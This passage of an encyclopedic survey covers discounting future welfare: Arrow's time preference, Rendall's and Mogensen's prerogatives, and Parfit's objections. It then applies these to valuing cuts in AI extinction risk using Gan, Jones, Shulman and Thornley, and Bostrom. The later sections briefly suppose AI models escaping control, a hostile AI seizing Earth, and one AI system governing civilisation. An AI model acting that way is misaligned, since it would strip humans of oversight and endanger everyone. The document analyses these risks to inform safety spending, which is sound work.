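Blackorby and colleagues show that with only two groups, such as the present generation and everyone after it, weights and a minimum are equivalent ways of describing a choice. But the minimum that matches a given β changes with the options available. A fixed minimum answers Arrow's complaint about excessive saving more directly because it caps the required sacrifice, which under a fixed β grows with the number of people who benefit.

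### Sacrifices for people who will be richer

Arrow's weights do not solve the problem he raised against a zero rate. In his example of an investment open only to the first generation, the total gain to later generations is infinite, and multiplying it by 0.5 leaves it infinite. The game does not solve the problem either, because later generations have no decision to make.

Rendall argues that any finite weight is outweighed once enough people benefit, and that ordinary discounting has the same defect. He starts with an example by the economist William Nordhaus, a critic of the Stern Review. In it, a "wrinkle" in the climate will lower yearly consumption per person from $130,000 to $129,870, beginning in two centuries and lasting forever. Nordhaus calculated that the Review's low discount rate would justify cutting present consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 per person for a year to prevent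 the wrinkle. A rate of 4% avoids this conclusion.

Rendall then imagines a much larger future population. People have shrunk to five inches tall, as in the film *Downsizing*, so the earth can support many more of them. At 4%, preventing a loss of $130 in two hundred years is worth about five cents today. If there are more than about 108,000 times as many people as now, the calculation again supports the sacrifice, even to prevent a loss that lasts only one year. The case is fanciful, but Arrow himself held that a sound ranking should handle unrealistic options, and the arithmetic does not depend on people shrinking.

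Rendall also thinks that the prerogative does not support discounting at a constant rate. People care more about their children than about strangers, but they do not care many times more about strangers born a century from now than about those born two centuries from now.

Rendall proposes a different kind of prerogative and illustrates it with a patient called Bill. Because of a computer error, the health service is about to treat Bill's rare disease. The treatment will spare him a year of severe pain, but the health service had meant to use the money to relieve ten million people of a day-long migraine. Rendall thinks Bill may keep quiet about the error, however many people have migraines.

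In another version, the money could shorten a year of severe pain to ten months for Bill and ten million others. If Bill reported the error, he would lose ten months of relief so that each of the others could gain two. His loss would still be far larger than anyone else's gain, but now he ought to report the error because the others are no longer much better off than he is. Rendall concludes that people may completely disregard benefits to those who will be much better off in any case. In other cases, they may give their own interests only a limited extra weight.

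This would give Arrow most of what he wanted without pure time preference. In the linear model, everyone who gains from heavy saving is richer than the people who save, so the present generation may decline to save that much. But the rule creates a sharp boundary between slightly richer people, whose benefits count, and much richer people, whose benefits do not count at all, and it is hard to say where that boundary lies.

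The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher offers a case in which the permission seems to extend further. A volcano will erupt in 2200 and permanently reduce everyone from the present American standard of living to that of 1980. Preventing the eruption would reduce every generation, including the present one, to the standard of 1985. Kelleher suggests that many people would let the present generation refuse, even though later generations would be poorer as a result. Rendall replies that this intuition depends on how comfortable life was in 1980. If the eruption would instead leave everyone as poor as people in Haiti today, he thinks refusing would clearly be wrong.

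He adds that it is not enough for future people to be richer on average. A forecast may include many futures in which they are rich and a few in which they are destitute, and their wealth in the good futures does not help them in the bad ones. He would therefore assess each future separately, ignore only the benefits to people who are much better off in it, and weight the results by probability.

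### Partiality towards nearer descendants

Another agent-relative argument appeals to family ties. Most people think they may favour their children over strangers, and their grandchildren too, though somewhat less. If the ties weaken with each generation, perhaps people may also care less about each successive generation. Stern, who rejected pure time preference, called this the "only ethical argument" for it with "some traction". Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, calls it discounting for kinship and defends it against two objections from Parfit.

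Parfit held that special ties make no difference when people inflict grave harm, so kinship cannot justify discounting such harm. Mogensen answers with a version of the trolley problem. Many people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. He adds that large policies change which people are born, and it is hard to say that a policy harmed people who would not have existed without it, even if they suffer greatly.

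Parfit also objected that discounting for kinship cannot support a constant rate. Family ties give descendants extra weight, but when those ties fade, descendants should still count for at least as much as living strangers, so the rate must fall towards zero. A falling rate produces inconsistent plans, since today's generation may want its successors to save an amount that those successors will not want to save. Mogensen accepts the falling rate but does not consider the inconsistency irrational. A person who keeps changing plans may be confused, but different generations are different people with different ties. Arrow's β leads to the same kind of disagreement between generations and can be defended in the same way.

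Kinship still supports much less discounting than economists often use. At 1.5% a year, people born in 500 years count for 1/1,710 as much as people today. By Parfit's standard, this would be acceptable only if one member of the present generation counted for more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. At Arrow's ρ of 1%, it would fall below that level after roughly 620 years.

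The argument from kinship also doesn't seem to apply to strangers' descendants. A citizen of a rich country who has to choose between helping poor foreigners now and those living in a century may be equally unrelated to both groups. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole, and that all future people will be descendants of people alive now. He leaves open how individual family ties together give humanity a reason to act.

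Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and argues that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save. This directly challenges the impartial view, whereas kinship and Arrow's β explain unequal concern by something other than the date.

Mogensen does not claim that kinship solves Arrow's original problem. If later generations never count for less than 1/500, a large enough future population can still outweigh the present one. He notes that a higher θ or different assumptions about technical progress might avoid extreme sacrifices, but he takes seriously the possibility that people living now owe such sacrifices.

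## What the positions imply for preventing an AI catastrophe

Arrow's chapter and lecture are about climate change and long-lived investments, not AI. Economists and philosophers have since used their own models to study how much people should give up to stop advanced AI from killing everyone. Any calculation that applies Arrow's ρ or β to extinction is an inference from his formulas that he might not have accepted.

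The choice between ρ, β and equal weights matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present, or the most important one. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) cites an estimate of 10,000 future people for each person alive today, even if humanity never leaves the earth. The choice of weights strongly affects how much those people matter now.

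### Three values for the same cut in risk

Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The programme is then worth a thousandth of the value of humanity's whole future. For simplicity, suppose also that total welfare is the same every year, so that value can be measured in years of present welfare.

If h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, welfare t years from now has the weight e^(−(ρ+h)t). Over all future years, these weights sum to 1/(ρ + h). At Arrow's ρ of 1%, the future is worth at most 100 years of present welfare, however low h is. The programme is therefore worth at most a tenth of a year of present welfare, or about five weeks.

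On the impartial view ρ is zero. If h is 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 years and the programme one year.

Arrow's other proposal gives every later generation the same weight, β. Even if β is only 0.01, a million-year future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, and the programme is worth ten years.

These examples assume futures of different lengths. The table compares the three weightings for the same two futures, in years of present welfare:

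| Weighting | Expected future of 1,000 years | Expected future of a million years |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1% | 91 | 100 |
| Equal weights (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| β = 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

The last row leaves out the present generation's remaining years, which count in full. A β of 0.01 gives the future less total weight than a ρ of 1% does if the expected future is short, but more if it exceeds about 10,000 years.

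The exponential rate gives the far future almost no weight. At a ρ of 1%, everything that happens more than 500 years from now is worth about eight months of present welfare. A constant β only reduces the far future's value by a fixed proportion, so a future a thousand times as long is still worth a thousand times as much.

Arrow's defence of ρ is weaker when applied to survival. In his game, β leads to a constant discount rate because each generation consumes part of the capital it inherits, but later generations cannot use up survival by saving too little. They may run new risks, but those are counted in h. The ethics Arrow offered as a foundation for ρ therefore gives no reason to discount survival at 1% a year. If the future is long, it gives survival a far higher value than discounting at ρ does.

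### A risk that policy can change

Extinction discounting, which discounts future welfare only for the chance that humanity will not survive until then, is the impartial alternative to pure time preference. Economists have proved that it is coherent, but they assumed that people cannot influence the risk of extinction. AI policy aims to change that risk, so the discount rate depends on the policy being evaluated.

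Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2% and a permanent safety programme would halve it. If ρ is zero, the programme doubles the value of the future from 500 to 1,000 years. An analyst who discounted both futures at 0.2% would find no gain, because yearly welfare is the same in each. This would treat the danger from AI as a reason to care less about the people it threatens. The analyst needs to calculate the chances of survival separately for each policy and compare the totals. If ρ is 1%, the gain falls from 500 years to less than eight.

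Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a hazard that depends on policy. An AI company divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Each month with a dangerous model carries some risk of losing control of it, and so does each step to a more capable one. Safety research lowers both risks. Slowing down gives that research more time but also adds months with a dangerous model.

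In Gan's main scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts this chance to 51%. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. These results depend on assumed levels of danger and are not forecasts.

Gan caps customers' losses in advance at about two months' worth of AI services, and so never has to put a value on survival. Arrow's ρ, at 1%, can supply that value. If losing control meant extinction, cutting its probability by 24 percentage points would be worth up to 24 years of the whole world's welfare, and cutting it by 11 points would be worth up to 11 years. Discounting at 1% therefore doesn't rule out a measure that reduces the risk this much while customers lose so little.

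### Whether the demand for excessive sacrifice returns

Arrow rejected a zero rate because it would require too much of the present generation. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, a talk on his paper *Moral demands and the far future*, shows that preventing extinction can raise the same problem. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that estimate, a utilitarian should prefer cutting the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point to saving 100 million people.

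Scheffler's prerogative does little to limit such demands. It would excuse someone from dying for that tiny cut in risk only if it let them value their own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. Mogensen calls weights of this size "beyond obscene".

Arrow's β has the same weakness. With a β of 0.01 and a future of a million years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points is worth 40 years of present welfare, roughly all that the present generation has left. At a ρ of 1%, only a cut of about 33 points could justify that sacrifice. The exponential rate protects the present generation only because it gives almost no weight to people in the far future.

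A higher θ, Dasgupta's remedy for excessive saving, does not reduce the sacrifice either. It makes extra consumption less valuable to rich descendants, but preventing extinction allows them to exist rather than making them richer. A higher θ may even increase the sacrifice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) recounts a 2007 argument by Robert Hall and Charles Jones that richer societies should spend a larger share of income on extending life, because as people get richer, the value of extra consumption falls quickly while the value of extra years does not.

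Still, preventing extinction differs from saving in ways that limit the burden. In Arrow's linear model, people can always invest more at the same return, but the best opportunities in safety research may run out long before spending on it reaches half of world income. In the model, every generation must also save heavily, whereas the danger from AI may be temporary.

Mogensen draws attention to this permanence. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford defended utilitarianism by arguing that it demands so much only because the world is in a constant state of emergency. The savings model contains no emergency or poverty, yet the demands are still extreme. An imminent risk of extinction is much closer to the kind of emergency Ashford had in mind, and people commonly accept large sacrifices in emergencies.

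Mogensen thinks Parfit's direct limit on how much people must sacrifice is a more sensible response than a discount rate. Under such a limit, ways to prevent extinction that require little sacrifice keep their full value, and people may refuse those that require ruinous sacrifice.

Advanced AI could also bring back the original savings problem. Returns to capital diminish partly because more machines share the same number of workers. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, output might become nearly proportional to capital, as in Arrow's linear model. This is an inference from his model. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume growth of 30% a year with advanced AI. In the linear model, with θ at 1.5 and ρ at zero, such growth requires a return of 45% and a savings ratio of two thirds.

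Arrow's remedy would barely reduce saving in this economy. The effect of ρ on the savings ratio depends on its size relative to the return on capital, so at a 45% return, a ρ of 1% lowers the ratio only from 67% to 65%. Lowering it to 25% would take a ρ of about 28%. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper makes the general point that avoiding excessive saving would require giving future welfare implausibly little weight.

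But the hardship would be brief. At 30% growth, consumption doubles about every 2.3 years. People who cut their consumption from three quarters of their income to one third would regain their old standard of living in less than three years, so a high savings ratio is a poor measure of sacrifice in an economy growing that fast.

### Lasting danger or a short period of it

The value of survival also depends on later dangers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

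If people reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2% and people reduced it by a tenth, the chance of survival would rise by only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth fifty centuries, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century in either case.

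Reducing extinction risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 50 years if the risk is 2% per century, but only five years if it is 20%. The people who think extinction is most likely therefore have the weakest case for treating its prevention as astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

Many of them do expect that. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the period when humanity has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain is back to a tenth of a century.

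Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model offers one argument that the danger will pass. In the model, as societies grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers into safety work and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

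Settling other planets would not help soon enough. It would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop an AI that had taken control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that can manage every other risk. This may be the most important case for AI policy. Gan assumes a dangerous period of only 18 months at full speed but does not argue that the danger will end then. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on an assumption that nobody can yet test.

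Thorstad also suggests that critics of longtermism could rely on a high extinction risk instead of pure time preference. But a 20% risk per century is only about 0.22% a year. To match Arrow's ρ of 1%, the risk would have to be 63% in every century.

If one accepts Arrow's ρ, how long the danger lasts makes little difference to the value of reducing it. Immediately cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% is worth about 1.6 years of present welfare if the danger never ends and at most two years if it ends at once. On the impartial view, the same cut is worth about ten years if the danger never ends and more than a thousand if it ends at once.

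### Spending for the sake of people alive today

An AI catastrophe would also kill people who are already alive, and their interests alone may justify a lot of spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per capita.

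The right amount to spend is lower, because money cannot remove the whole risk. Jones's main example makes these assumptions:

- AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People discount their own future welfare at 1% a year, θ is 2, and later generations count for nothing.

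Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The discount rate is the same as Arrow's ρ. The model's utility function also includes a constant, which Arrow's savings model lacks. With θ above 1, Arrow's function is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction would be an improvement if it were assigned a utility of zero.

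The weakest assumption is how well spending works, because there is little evidence on it. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other parameters. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) in January that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

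Giving later generations even modest weight raises these figures considerably. If Jones adds a future population only as large as the present one, the figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Growiec and Prettner count all later years but discount welfare at 3%, three times Arrow's rate. They find that even if the risk of catastrophe is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it.

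In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit rules that the US government already uses. They consider a ten-year package, costing less than $400 billion, to guard against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Up to $10 billion of that might go to AI safety and governance. They judge that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more.

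That cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if only their benefit is counted. However, the 0.1 points are a judgement, and the calculation does not isolate the effect of the AI measures.

Concern for living people can favour taking risks with AI. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. This calculation ignores future generations, whose interests could justify a very long delay if the delay made AI safer.

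Pure time preference makes such a gamble less appealing, because most of the extra years are far in the future. With constant death rates, a ρ of 1% lowers Bostrom's threshold from 97% to about 69%, and a ρ of 3% lowers it to about 44%. Bostrom also finds that discounting usually favours waiting while safety improves. However, discounting can favour an earlier launch if AI would make life much better as well as longer.

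Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a longtermist policy would. The most effective measures also protect living people, and each further measure adds less. The main exception is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They would save few people alive today and might be useless against a hostile AI. Almost all of their benefit would go to later generations, so their value depends directly on ρ or β. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.
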